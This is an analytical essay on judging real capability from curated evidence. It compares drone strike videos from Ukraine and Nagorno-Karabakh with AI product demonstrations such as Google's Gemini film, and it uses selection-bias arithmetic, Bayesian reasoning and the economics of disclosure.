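# Inferring true capability from curated demonstrations in war and in AI

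## What a curated demonstration is and what it leaves out

A curated demonstration is evidence of performance selected for publication by someone with an interest in how others interpret it. Armies post videos of drone strikes that hit. AI companies post videos of their systems at work and choose which test scores to announce. At first, outsiders often have little else from which to estimate what a weapon or an AI system can really do. Their estimate will be wrong if they believe all of this evidence or ignore it.

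### A howitzer and a duck

On 26 October 2021 the Ukrainian general staff posted a video of the control screen of a Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone, over eastern Ukraine. According to Cranny-Evans and Bullock (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, it shows three people working what appears to be a D-30, a towed 122 mm howitzer belonging to Russia-backed separatists. Something explodes "on or near" the gun, and the gunners dive for cover and run away. The camera then zooms out to show that the gun is one of three.

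The general staff claimed more, saying in a statement quoted by RFE/RL that the drone had destroyed "one artillery piece with a crew" and that the shelling of Ukrainian positions then stopped. That wording could suggest that the crew died, although the clip shows them running. VOA's *How Russia Distorted a Ukrainian Drone Strike in Donbas* also treats the howitzer as destroyed, but mentions two gunners running away, while the Janes writers counted three. The three accounts of this short clip therefore differ on the damage and on the number of people in the frame.

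A viewer can safely conclude that a Ukrainian TB2 found an artillery position and landed a munition close enough to one gun to scatter its crew. The loss of the gun is plausible, but the cautious Janes wording suggests that this claim rests partly on the general staff's word. The clip gives no evidence of how often a TB2 could repeat the strike.

The AI example is Google's December 2023 film of its new system, Gemini. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) describes a passage in which a squiggly line gradually becomes a drawing of a duck, and Gemini recognises each stage and offers facts about ducks, apparently in real time. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the team had shot the footage first and then prompted the system with still frames and typed text, although the film looked like a spoken conversation over live video. According to Assembly Magazine, which retold the Bloomberg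 story, the researchers picked the best interactions and edited them together with a synthetic voice.

Google had itself published many of the details. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post by a creative director at the company, set out some of the prompts. Given a single photo of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. Given three photos of hands together and the hint "it's a game", it named rock, paper, scissors. For a cup-and-ball trick, the team gave Gemini a written format for tracking the ball and two worked examples before testing it on a swap it hadn't seen, which it got right. Chen added that it won't always get these right and that it sometimes fails when two empty cups are swapped, but he didn't say how often.

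The film shows that Gemini produced those answers with that kind of help, but not that anyone could sit down with a pen, talk to Gemini and get the same result.

### What the two videos can support

Each video is decent evidence that a system has done something at least once (an existence claim). Most viewers want to know how often the system succeeds under stated conditions (a rate claim). For that they need the denominator, which is the full set of attempts.

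The video of the howitzer strike doesn't show how many attempts Ukraine had made with the TB2. The general staff announced the strike as Ukraine's first use of the drone in combat, which implies one success in one attempt, but the announcement came after a hit. If a bomb had landed in an empty field the week before, the general staff would have had little reason to post the footage, and the later strike would still have been the first that the public heard of. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the video of the hit would look the same if it had.

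What matters here is the publication rule: how likely the publisher is to release a success, and how likely to release a failure. If the two chances are equal, the published clips are a fair sample, if perhaps a small one. If failures never come out, a single clip is compatible with almost any success rate above zero. (How far a known or guessed publication rule can narrow that range is a matter of simple probability.)

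A curated demonstration can still show that a system has done something at least once. When the coding company Cursor announced in January 2026 that its AI agents had built a web browser, Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, compiled the published code and got a working window with some obvious display glitches. That result would stand however many earlier attempts had failed. A claim about how often a system succeeds needs much more evidence. The head of the robotics company Figure at least gave a total when claiming that its robots had sorted over 30,000 packages with "zero failures", as reported in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*.

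Four questions cover most of what a viewer needs to ask:

1. What exactly happened?
2. Out of how many attempts?
3. Under what conditions, and with what help?
4. What would the publisher have shown had things gone otherwise?

In the Gemini film, the model replied correctly to still images and text, but the number of attempts is unknown. It was given hints and worked examples, and Chen deserves credit for listing them. If the cup trick had gone wrong, Google would most likely have shown another take in which it went right. The TB2 clip leaves the conditions unclear. Ukraine's general staff said that the drone never crossed the front line, but the video doesn't show what air defences, if any, the separatists had nearby.

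### The weapons and the AI terms

The Bayraktar TB2 is a reusable aircraft that attacks targets with missiles or guided bombs. Stein (2021), in *Say Hello to Turkey's Little Friend*, judged it well suited to small wars against opponents with poor air defences, and unlikely to survive against a modern one. Older air defence systems also shot down a fair number in Syria and Libya, but the TB2 was cheap enough for Turkey to keep flying it. The clips that Turkey spliced together and spread on social media showed the TB2's kills.

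A loitering munition is a purpose-built weapon that circles, finds a target and dives into it, so it can strike at most once. Azerbaijan used Israeli-made ones in its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Stein thought they mattered more in that war than the TB2 did, despite the TB2's fame.

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers through its camera, usually into the target, which destroys the drone. The pilot's commands travel by radio or through a very thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Both sides in Ukraine use thousands of them every day, and by Ukrainian estimates they and other drones contribute to up to 80% of Russian targets hit, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That figure is the share of hits that involve drones, so it doesn't show how many drones miss. PetaPixel's *The FPV Drone Footage From Ukraine Is Unprecedented*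 (2026) gives some idea of the waste, describing pilots willing to use as many as half a dozen drones on a single soldier.

In AI, a model is the trained system that produces the answers. Companies often sell several models under one name, so the one in a demonstration may not be the one the public can use. The Gemini film used the strongest version, Gemini Ultra, which Google had not yet released. Google's public chatbot ran on the weaker Gemini Pro, which Robison put at roughly the level of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Gemini Ultra reportedly beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 30 of 32 benchmarks.

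A harness is the software, tools and instructions placed around a model when someone tests or uses it. Cursor's browser shows how much a harness can add. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Cursor organised hundreds of agents, copies of a model that work through a task step by step, into planners, workers and judges. A person using the same model through a chat window would be using something quite different. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and risks. It usually contains far more than a product video, but the developer still decides what goes into it.

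### Why drones make the problem worse

A drone pilot needs a camera to fly, so footage of every success already exists and is easy to share, whereas an artillery shell records nothing. In *Commercial-off-the-shelf*, Hunger (2025) traced how images made for operating the drone reappear on social media as propaganda and as "proof of work".

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the typical clip on the messaging app Telegram as following a tank or a soldier until there is a big flash and the screen goes to fuzz. Video from a drone lost to jamming, meaning radio interference that cuts its control, video or navigation signal, can also end in fuzz, but it ends sooner, perhaps over an empty field, and shows nothing that anyone would want to post.

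Sandor Fabian, a former lieutenant colonel in the Hungarian special forces, argued in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the public sees a curated sample of what happens on the battlefield. People record and share successful drone missions, but failed missions almost never go viral, and few videos show a drone losing its signal, crashing with a dead battery or falling for camouflage. Military organisations track sorties (individual drone flights on a mission), success rates, maintenance and how fast they have to replace losses. Fabian also pointed out that a strike is the end of a long chain of intelligence work, communications and supply, nearly all of which happens off camera.

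The number of flights makes the effect stronger. According to Fabian, Ukraine used nine thousand drones a day in 2025. If all of them had flown strike missions and nineteen out of twenty had failed, there would still have been 450 successes to post each day. Someone scrolling through that many successes would probably come away thinking that drones hardly ever miss.

Fabian argues more broadly that drones are an evolution in warfare rather than a revolution, but the sampling argument doesn't establish this. A biased sample leaves the success rate unknown, which doesn't mean it is low, and the essay has no count of failures. Some small-scale counts do exist, such as one FPV operator's account in War on the Rocks, where the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent once missions aborted beforehand are included. Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre likewise warned of a "visibility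 bias" that turns exceptional cases into claims of general effectiveness, though they noted that the war has also produced open reporting on failures.

In Defense One's *US shouldn't learn the wrong lessons about Ukraine’s drones, expert says* (2024), Michael Kofman, a Carnegie Endowment analyst who regularly travels to the front, says that even the least successful units will probably show their best strikes. If so, the clips can't be used to rank units, since a poor unit and an excellent one may post much the same footage. An explosion on film also doesn't always mean that the target was destroyed. The crew of one Bradley, an American armoured vehicle, told Kofman that it had taken more than 20 hits from FPV drones.

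### Real clips, false impressions

A demonstration can mislead by fabrication, showing something that didn't happen or didn't happen as it appears to, or by selection, showing real events and leaving others out. The Gemini film did some of both. Google selected the best interactions, and it misrepresented them by presenting typed prompts and still frames as talk over live video. When the Google vice president Sissie Hsiao called the video "completely real", she meant that the prompts and responses were genuine, which didn't address the selection or the misrepresentation.

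The film's small print covered only speed and length. The law firm Kelley Drye noted that the film opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", while a description below it, behind a "more" button, disclosed reduced delays and shortened outputs. Viewers had to follow a link to the blog post to learn about the stills and typed prompts. The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body later asked whether the film accurately showed Gemini responding to voice and video. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), the body never ruled on the merits, and Google agreed to unlist the standalone film and leave it viewable alongside the blog post. That is a reasonable remedy for the misleading presentation, but viewers still don't know how many takes there were.

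Turkey's 2020 campaign in northern Syria shows more clearly how a selection of authentic clips can create a false impression. By Stein's account, the TB2 destroyed a great deal of Syrian government armour and some air defence vehicles, and Turkey quickly released the footage. The town Turkey was trying to defend still fell, and the ceasefire met none of Turkey's initial demands, but the videos reinforced the idea of a decisive victory.

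Authenticating footage is therefore useful but limited. In Ukraine, drone units now submit strike videos to earn points, which they can exchange for more drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the head of the agency behind the scheme: "The more you destroy, the more you receive." According to official figures in Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, drones "eliminated" more than 18,000 enemy combatants in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, with each case confirmed on video. Even if every confirmation is sound, the total includes only successes, not failed attempts. It could have doubled because drones got better or because there were more of them. The government had also just doubled the points for hitting personnel. Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* also raises the possibility that a unit free to choose would not submit footage of questionable attacks.

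Selection can also hide strengths. Kofman said that Ukrainian drones were increasingly laying mines and hauling supplies, work that draws far less attention than strikes. Some units told him that small drones flew up to half of their resupply missions. Anyone judging drones only by strike videos would have missed most of that work, and assuming that the videos exaggerated drones' abilities would have made the estimate worse. OpenAI and others call a similar gap in AI a "capabilities overhang", which Goldman explained as the idea that the most advanced models can do much more than the products already on the market reveal.

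## Working out how much a selected success can prove

A viewer who knew the publication rule exactly could correct for it with simple arithmetic. Outsiders never know it exactly, but the arithmetic still shows how much a small mistake about the rule can distort an estimate.

### The share of successes among published cases

Let p be a system's true success rate, s the chance that its owner publishes a given success, and f the chance that its owner publishes a given failure. Out of all attempts, a fraction ps are successes that come out and a fraction (1 − p)f are failures that come out. The share of successes among published cases is therefore

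ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that a drone unit posts half of its hits and one in 200 of its misses, so that s = 0.5 and f = 0.005. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the worked examples below.) Over 1,000 sorties, the public would see roughly this:

| True success rate | Hits posted | Misses posted | Hits as a share of posted clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 5 | 84% |
| 20% | 100 | 4 | 96% |
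| 60% | 300 | 2 | 99% |

A unit that hits 20% of the time and a unit that hits 60% of the time have almost the same record on social media. Even a unit that hits only 5% of the time appears to hit most of the time.

The formula is easier to work backwards when written in odds. The odds of success among published cases equal the true odds multiplied by s/f, which is 100 here. The 20% unit has true odds of 1 to 4 and published odds of 25 to 1, and a viewer who knew the factor was 100 could divide by it to recover the true odds. But a 20% unit that was 600 times as likely to post a given hit as a given miss would have the same published share as the 60% unit in the table. It's hard to see how a viewer could tell a factor of 100 from a factor of 600 from the clips.

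The number of posted hits is more helpful than their share. If the 20% unit and the 60% unit each flew 1,000 sorties and posted about half of their hits, the 60% unit would post three times as many. Someone who knew those sortie counts and posting rates could easily tell the units apart, but the number of sorties is usually unknown.

The model also treats all hits alike. In practice, a unit is surely more likely to post a burning tank than a scratched one. The formula still holds if s is the average over all hits, but the posted hits will look better than the typical hit.

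### Updating on one published success

Often we have only a single impressive demonstration, not a stream of clips to count. The right way to learn from it is to use Bayes' rule. We start with the odds between two hypotheses before seeing the evidence, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

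A viewer might give even odds to two hypotheses about a system, that it succeeds 50% of the time and that it succeeds 5% of the time. If its owner made one attempt and would have published the result either way, a success is ten times as likely from the 50% system. A video of a success should then make the viewer about 91% confident that the system is the stronger one.

Now suppose the owner could make up to 100 attempts and would show only a success. The viewer sees a success if at least one attempt works, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^100. (AI researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.) It is practically 100% for the 50% system and 99.4% for the 5% system, so the video provides almost no evidence about which system made it.

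| Attempts available | Chance that a 5% system yields a success to show | Chance that a 50% system does | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the 50% system, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 99.4% | practically 100% | 1.006 | 50% |

Most of the evidence has gone by 20 attempts, which is not many for someone making a promotional film.

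Usually the viewer doesn't know which row applies. The correct calculation then averages each system's chance of producing a success across the rows and takes the ratio of those averages, rather than averaging the likelihood ratios. If one attempt and 100 attempts seem equally plausible, the 50% system yields a success to show 75% of the time and the 5% system about 52% of the time, for a ratio of only 1.4. The ratio is this low because a weak system with a success to show most likely had many tries, so the success also suggests hidden attempts.

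The video still provides some evidence of capability. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success in 100 tries less than 10% of the time, so the video favours the 50% system over that one by about ten to one. As a rough guide, a success picked from k attempts is evidence against success rates well below 1/k but does little to distinguish between rates above 1/k.

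Several distinct successes are also much better evidence than one, if there is an upper limit on the number of attempts. Ten hits from at most 100 attempts would be strong evidence that the success rate is above 5%, since a system with a 5% rate gets ten or more hits in 100 attempts only about 3% of the time. But if a force flies thousands of drones a day, ten hits show very little about its success rate.

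### What to infer when nothing appears

The same reasoning applies to silence, which is stronger evidence of failure when a company usually publishes its successes. Suppose a company is known to have run one test, which it had an even chance of passing, and publishes no result. If it publishes half of its successes and one in 200 of its failures, the chance that it passed falls from 50% to 33%. If it instead publishes 95% of its successes and the same share of its failures, the chance falls to about 5%.

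Two economists concluded in 1981 that, under the right conditions, a seller can't gain by hiding anything. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gave the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same logic, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. A seller who knows that buyers think this way does best by giving the true number.

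Suppose AI companies have test scores between 0 and 100, and viewers at first assume that any unpublished score is average, say 50. Every company with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. Only scores of 50 or below remain unpublished, so viewers lower their guess to 25, and every company above 25 gains by publishing. This continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

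The steps depend on premises that are easy to miss:

1. The audience can verify results. Otherwise a company with a score of 20 could announce 90.
2. Publishing costs nothing. Otherwise a company that stood to gain a single point in the viewers' estimate might not bother.
3. The audience knows that the result exists. Otherwise a company with a bad score could pass for one that never ran the test.
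4. The audience draws the harsh conclusion, and the company expects it to.

Competition and reputation aren't on the list. Grossman considered a monopolist whose customers would never come back, because that seller has the strongest motive to mislead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this assumes the buyer can, in effect, verify both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know". A drone unit or an AI company can hardly ever prove that statement to an outsider. Milgrom suggested modelling a seller whose number of data points nobody can check, which is very close to the problem of hidden attempts, but did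 not do so.

In a variant of the model that is closer to a highlights reel, the buyer has time to examine only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, and in equilibrium the salesman shows the k most favourable. The buyer then assumes that every unseen item is no better than the worst one shown, an inference that works only because the buyer knows N. If a company is known to have recorded 50 runs and shows five, it is sensible to infer that the other 45 were at most as good as the weakest of the five.

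### Why publishers still get away with silence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His explanation relaxes the third premise. If investors aren't sure that a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

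A simple example shows which scores a company would hide. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company ran a test, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and viewers reason correctly. The company will publish scores above about 41 and withhold the rest. Viewers who see no score will estimate 41, a weighted average of untested systems, which average 50, and concealed scores, which average about 21. If viewers are 90% sure that the company ran the test, the cut-off drops to about 24. Learning that a test took place is therefore valuable even when the result stays secret, because viewers will then infer a lower score from the company's silence.

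A viewer can also be too cynical. In this example, a viewer who took unravelling literally would rate every silent company at zero, which is 41 points too low on average when half of all companies never ran the test.

The argument also fails when disclosure is costly, as Grossman said. Suppose publishing a score costs a company as much as ten points of public esteem are worth to it. Companies with scores below 20 will then stay silent. Their scores average 10, so a company with exactly 20 would gain ten points of esteem by publishing, just enough to cover the cost.

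That calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount by publishing. When secrecy matters, those with the best results may lose the most. An army that has found a way to fly through a new kind of jamming reveals useful information by posting the footage, and an AI company may not want rivals to learn what is possible. If these losses outweigh the gain in prestige, the strongest results stay hidden along with the weakest, and silence is no longer clear evidence of failure. Dye set aside this kind of proprietary information because the reasons for withholding it are obvious, but it may be the more important case for weapons and frontier AI.

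Jin, Luca and Martin tested how sceptical audiences are in the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

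Companies can benefit from silence even when viewers are only slightly too trusting. Suppose that scores again run evenly from 0 to 100 and that viewers treat silence as a score of 30, rather than the zero that full unravelling would require. Every company below 30 then stays silent. Those companies average 15, so viewers overrate them by 15 points on average. Viewers would discover the error only through feedback, which a laboratory can provide within minutes. Someone watching strike videos or product launches may wait months to learn what was missing, if the information ever comes out. Real audiences therefore probably do worse than Jin and colleagues' receivers did with feedback, though the experiment doesn't test this.

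### When the best result is better evidence than a random one

An evaluator should sometimes prefer the publisher's best result to a random one, although selection has only destroyed information in the cases discussed so far. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a random result with one who sees the highest of k results, where each result is the system's true level plus random noise. One of its examples is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on whichever they prefer. The examiners know that the flattering performance they see is the better of two.

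Whether selection helps the evaluator depends on the shape of the noise. With normal noise (the bell curve), the best of k draws is more informative than a random draw, and increasingly so as k grows. Very high draws are so rare that the best of many is fairly predictable, so the evaluator can subtract the expected boost and be left with less noise than in a random draw. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, so the best draw is more often an extreme outlier, and selection makes the result less informative. The Gumbel distribution lies between these two, and with it selection shifts every result upwards by a known amount and changes nothing else.

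The way the publisher selects matters just as much. Take two systems with true levels of 50 and 60 on some test, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 10:

| What the evaluator sees | Average for the weaker system | Average for the stronger system | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random score | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| The best of ten scores | 65 | 75 | 6 |
| A score published because it passed 80 | 83 | 84 | about 3 |

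Showing the best of ten runs keeps the whole ten-point gap between the systems and removes about 40% of the noise. Releasing only scores above a fixed bar shrinks the gap to about one point, because the released scores from both systems sit just over the bar. Di Tillio and colleagues prove more generally that, with normal noise, showing the best of a larger batch helps the evaluator and raising the bar for publication hurts. A clip presented as the best of ten runs is therefore much better evidence than one presented only as a run that went well, even if the two look equally good.

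The evaluator has to know k at least approximately. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about k does no great harm but that larger uncertainty tends to leave the evaluator worse off, and they describe the full effect of uncertainty as an open problem. An evaluator who doesn't realise the evidence was selected will end up accepting everything as k grows. Mild selection can still help an unsuspecting evaluator who was somewhat inclined to reject, because the inflated score happens to offset the evaluator's caution.

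Their main results also assume scores on a continuous scale, so they don't carry over directly to hits and misses. The best of 100 attempts was nearly useless for telling a 5% system from a 50% system, but it can be more informative than a random attempt when success is very rare. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system can do something difficult 1% of the time or only 0.01% of the time. A single random attempt will almost certainly fail either way, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. Given 100 attempts, the better system will have a success to show 63% of the time and the worse one only 1% of the time. Asking for a system's best effort is the right approach for feats at the edge of what it can do, as long as nobody treats the result as a success rate.

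### Critics select too

People who dislike a weapon or distrust a company selectively publish its failures. An army attacked by drones will readily film the wreckage of those that crashed, and screenshots of a chatbot's silly mistakes spread more widely than screenshots of its correct answers. We can model a critic by swapping the chances of publishing a success and a failure, so that s = 0.005 and f = 0.5. Successes then make up 1.5% of the cases the critic circulates for a system that works 60% of the time, and 0.25% for one that works 20% of the time, so both systems look hopeless. Even a system that works 95% of the time would appear to fail in 84% of cases.

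A single failure found by a determined critic is weak evidence, just as a promoter's selected success is. A critic who tests a system 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one failure, even if the system succeeds 95% of the time. One failure does refute a claim of perfection, such as Figure's "zero failures", but it hardly helps to show whether a system fails 5% of the time or 50%.

This kind of selection can happen without hostility. The Bradley crew whose vehicle took more than 20 FPV hits lived to tell Michael Kofman about it. A crew killed by the first drone could not have told him what happened to them. The surviving crew's account is good evidence that a Bradley can survive that many hits, but weak evidence of how often one does.

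The worst of k results can be informative in the same way as the best. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal noise an evaluator gains from seeing either extreme, provided that k is known. They also show that selecting more heavily for the best and selecting more heavily for the worst can't both be harmful. An evaluator who sees one of two results and knows whether it was the better or the worse has all the information in a random draw, plus the result's rank.

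The share of successes in the promoters' and critics' combined clips equals a system's true success rate only if successes and failures are equally likely to reach the viewer. Otherwise, the truth may not lie midway between what the two sides show. If a success is four times as likely to circulate as a failure, a system that works 20% of the time will produce an even split. A system that works 80% of the time will also produce an even split if a failure is four times as likely to circulate as a success.

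## Estimating from published strikes in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan won a 44-day war against Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region within Azerbaijan's recognised borders that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan's Ministry of Defence released new drone strike videos on 30 of those days, and many people abroad concluded that drones had won the war almost alone. Enough data has since come out to test that conclusion, though there is still no count of misses.

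### The verdict of December 2020

In *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, published a month after the ceasefire, Rubin (2020) called the conflict the first in which drones "won a war from the air". Rubin, the founding director of Israel's missile defence organisation, relied heavily on videos of the strikes and on a tally of Armenian losses that the Dutch website Oryx had compiled from published images. In some clips, the radars of air defence vehicles are still turning a moment before impact. Rubin was struck by how helpless the vehicles looked and suspected that electronic warfare had blinded them.

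The clips were filmed from the attacking drone or another one nearby, so they come from occasions when the defenders had failed to shoot down the drone that was filming.

There is other evidence that the defenders struggled. Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones, but *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) lists only 26 from Oryx's records, two of them TB2s. That is a minimum, since Oryx includes only losses with a picture, but it is far below Armenia's claim.

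Rubin also reported much that doesn't fit the verdict. Azerbaijani troops advanced no more than about 20 km in the first week, against stiff resistance, and took almost four weeks to cross the southern lowlands. The paper's summary, which is probably the part most people read, includes none of this.

Kofman (2020) gave a more cautious reading the same month in *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*. Kofman thought larger powers would be mistaken to ignore the war but, according to a news summary, *Military lessons of Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (2020), saw the drones' success as confirming an old lesson about what airpower does to a large ground force with poor air defences.

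The war also advertised Turkey's drones, as Turkey's campaign in Syria had. Stein thought strike footage helped drive foreign interest in buying the TB2. Azerbaijan's videos suited this purpose well because TB2s filmed the vast majority of them, according to *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022). Some of the videos, though it isn't clear how many, show a loitering munition destroying the target while a TB2 films. A viewer who recognised the TB2's display could easily credit the TB2 with another weapon's kill.

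The TB2 is a fairly ordinary aircraft. It costs less than $5 million, carries under 100 kg, cruises at 130 km/h and has to stay within 150 km of its control station because it has no satellite link (Péria-Peigné, 2023, *TB2 Bayraktar*).

### How much did the drones destroy?

Hecht complained that most articles about the war gave opinions without data, and set out to see what the available numbers could show. On 1 December 2020 Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, announced how much Armenian equipment his forces had destroyed and captured. Hecht excluded the captured items and compared the rest with Oryx's collection, in which every entry has a photograph or video.

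The collection covered nearly 60% of the equipment Aliyev claimed had been destroyed. Drones had destroyed 563 of the items in it, or 75%. Other weapons, or weapons that nobody could identify from the images, had destroyed the rest.

These percentages imply that Aliyev claimed roughly 1,250 destroyed items. About 750 of them have pictures, and drones account for 563 of those. Nobody outside knows what destroyed the other 500. If drones destroyed none of the 500, their share of the total is 563 out of 1,250, or 45%. If they destroyed all of them, it is 1,063 out of 1,250, or 85%. (The upper figure could be a little higher, because drones may have destroyed some of the photographed items that Oryx couldn't attribute.)

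The range is wide, but calculating it requires no guess about how Azerbaijan chose its videos. Adding such a guess lets the odds formula for published cases give a single number. Among photographed items, the odds of a drone kill are 3 to 1. If drone kills were twice as likely as other kills to be photographed, the true odds were 1.5 to 1, meaning drones made 60% of the kills.

| Assumption about the pictures | Items destroyed by drones | Share of Aliyev's total |
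|---|---|---|
| Every drone kill has a picture | 563 | 45% |
| Drone kills were twice as likely to have one | 750 | 60% |
| All kills were equally likely to have one | 938 | 75% |
| Every kill by another weapon has a picture | 1,063 | 85% |

The third row simply extends the sample to the whole, as Hecht does in one calculation. Its estimate is probably too high, because a drone films its own strikes and a howitzer doesn't. On the other hand, Azerbaijan surely didn't release everything, and its troops could photograph wrecks on captured ground, whatever had destroyed them. A share between 50% and 75% seems most likely, but this is a judgement about the publication rule that the data can't confirm.

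The most useful record for narrowing the range would be a list of where the unphotographed items were hit. Hecht argues that drones destroyed nearly all of the trucks, because most were too far behind the front for artillery to be a likely cause. If many of the missing 500 were trucks, the lower bound should rise. Azerbaijan also flew about 600 sorties with crewed aircraft, mostly ground attack jets and helicopters, and there is only anecdotal information about what they hit. Their mission reports would show how many of the 500 were theirs. Azerbaijan could settle most of the question by opening its archive of drone footage, including strikes it never published.

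### If the official total is wrong

All of these percentages assume Aliyev's total is correct, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Azerbaijan's running total of air defence targets destroyed had reached 61 by 7 October. On 9 October the ministry cut it to 27. The same evening it cut its figure for tanks and other armoured vehicles from 275 to 232, and for artillery from 286 to 242. Perhaps officials had counted some targets twice or believed optimistic reports from the front, but they had published the earlier figures as fact.

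The air defence total rose again, to 73, in Aliyev's final statement. Rubin put Armenia's entire pre-war stock of mobile air defence systems at about 40. The figures may not cover the same equipment, since the 73 could include separate radars and larger fixed systems, but the comparison still gives reason to doubt Aliyev's total.

If Azerbaijan inflated its total for Armenian losses, removing the invented items would raise the lower bound on the drones' share, because the 563 drone kills all have pictures and would still count. If Armenia really lost 1,000 items, the drones' share would be between 56% and 81%. If it lost only the 750 with pictures, the share would be 75%. An inflated total would therefore not necessarily overstate the drones' share of the losses.

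Comparing the two sides' losses is much harder. Armenia claimed to have destroyed 784 tanks and other armoured vehicles, and a senior Armenian general who resigned after the war said his ministry's statements had been lies. Oryx could confirm 91 such vehicles destroyed. But Hecht points out that Armenia had far fewer cameras over the battlefield, because it had no armed drones. The difference between the two sides' photographed losses therefore partly reflects how many cameras each side had.

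We can also put a rough bound on the TB2's contribution. Calcara and colleagues list about 240 Azerbaijani loitering munitions of four types. If that list is complete and each munition destroyed at most one item, they account for at most 240 of the 563 kills, which leaves at least 323 for the TB2. This is hard to reconcile with Stein's view that loitering munitions mattered more. But the list may well be incomplete, and a count gives a truck the same weight as an air defence radar.

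### From destroyed equipment to victory

The 563 confirmed kills come to about 13 a day. Hecht gets 22 a day by extending the sample's 75% to Aliyev's whole total, but still doesn't consider this an overwhelming rate of destruction. On 14 days, Azerbaijan published no new strike videos. It may have had none or preferred not to release them, though Armenia itself reported at least four days without drone strikes.

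The daily average isn't a very good test of whether drones were decisive, because Armenia's army was small and thirteen items a day for six weeks was a lot for it to lose. It had about 400 tanks, according to the public estimates that Rubin used. Rubin calculated that it lost about half of them to all causes, while Calcara and colleagues put the share destroyed at about a third.

The casualty figures are better evidence. Azerbaijan acknowledged at least 2,900 dead, and because governments seldom exaggerate their own losses, the true number is unlikely to be lower. Armenia's dead and missing came to almost 4,000, less than one and a half times as many. Azerbaijan's infantry would not have died in such numbers if drones had defeated the Armenian army before the infantry advanced.

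Hecht adds that Azerbaijan's ground attacks failed repeatedly in the first days. Official statements from those days list liberated villages, but journalists who later visited some "liberated" villages found Armenians still holding them. Like the drone videos, some footage of the ground war was curated. Azerbaijani teams apparently slipped behind the lines with cameras, filmed themselves taking a place, and left.

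The drones mostly hit targets behind the front. Artillery made up 38% of the photographed drone kills, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles only 22%. Armenian soldiers in the trenches therefore had less and less artillery support, fewer reserves and less ammunition, but Azerbaijani infantry still had to fight them. Because the drones and the infantry depended on each other, it makes little sense to divide the victory into a share for each. Hecht concludes that nobody can compute those shares from the available data.

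The capture of Shusha, the hilltop city whose fall ended the war, is the nearest thing to a test of Azerbaijan's forces without drones. According to Calcara and colleagues, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it. When they attacked, fog prevented drones from striking the defenders' armoured vehicles. The special forces took the city from some 2,000 Armenian troops in street fighting, with rocket-propelled grenades, anti-tank missiles and artillery. But drone strikes had already worn down the Armenian army for weeks, so the battle doesn't show what Azerbaijan could have done without drones from the start.

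Azerbaijan also outspent Armenia on defence by more than three to one in 2020, and European Security & Defence (2021) judged its victory unsurprising given the forces on each side. Azerbaijan might well have won without drones, though more slowly and with more deaths, so its victory is weak evidence of how effective the drones were. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage*, a journal article comparing the two Karabakh wars, puts more weight on politics, diplomacy and military forecasting than on technology.

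### Would it work against a stronger opponent?

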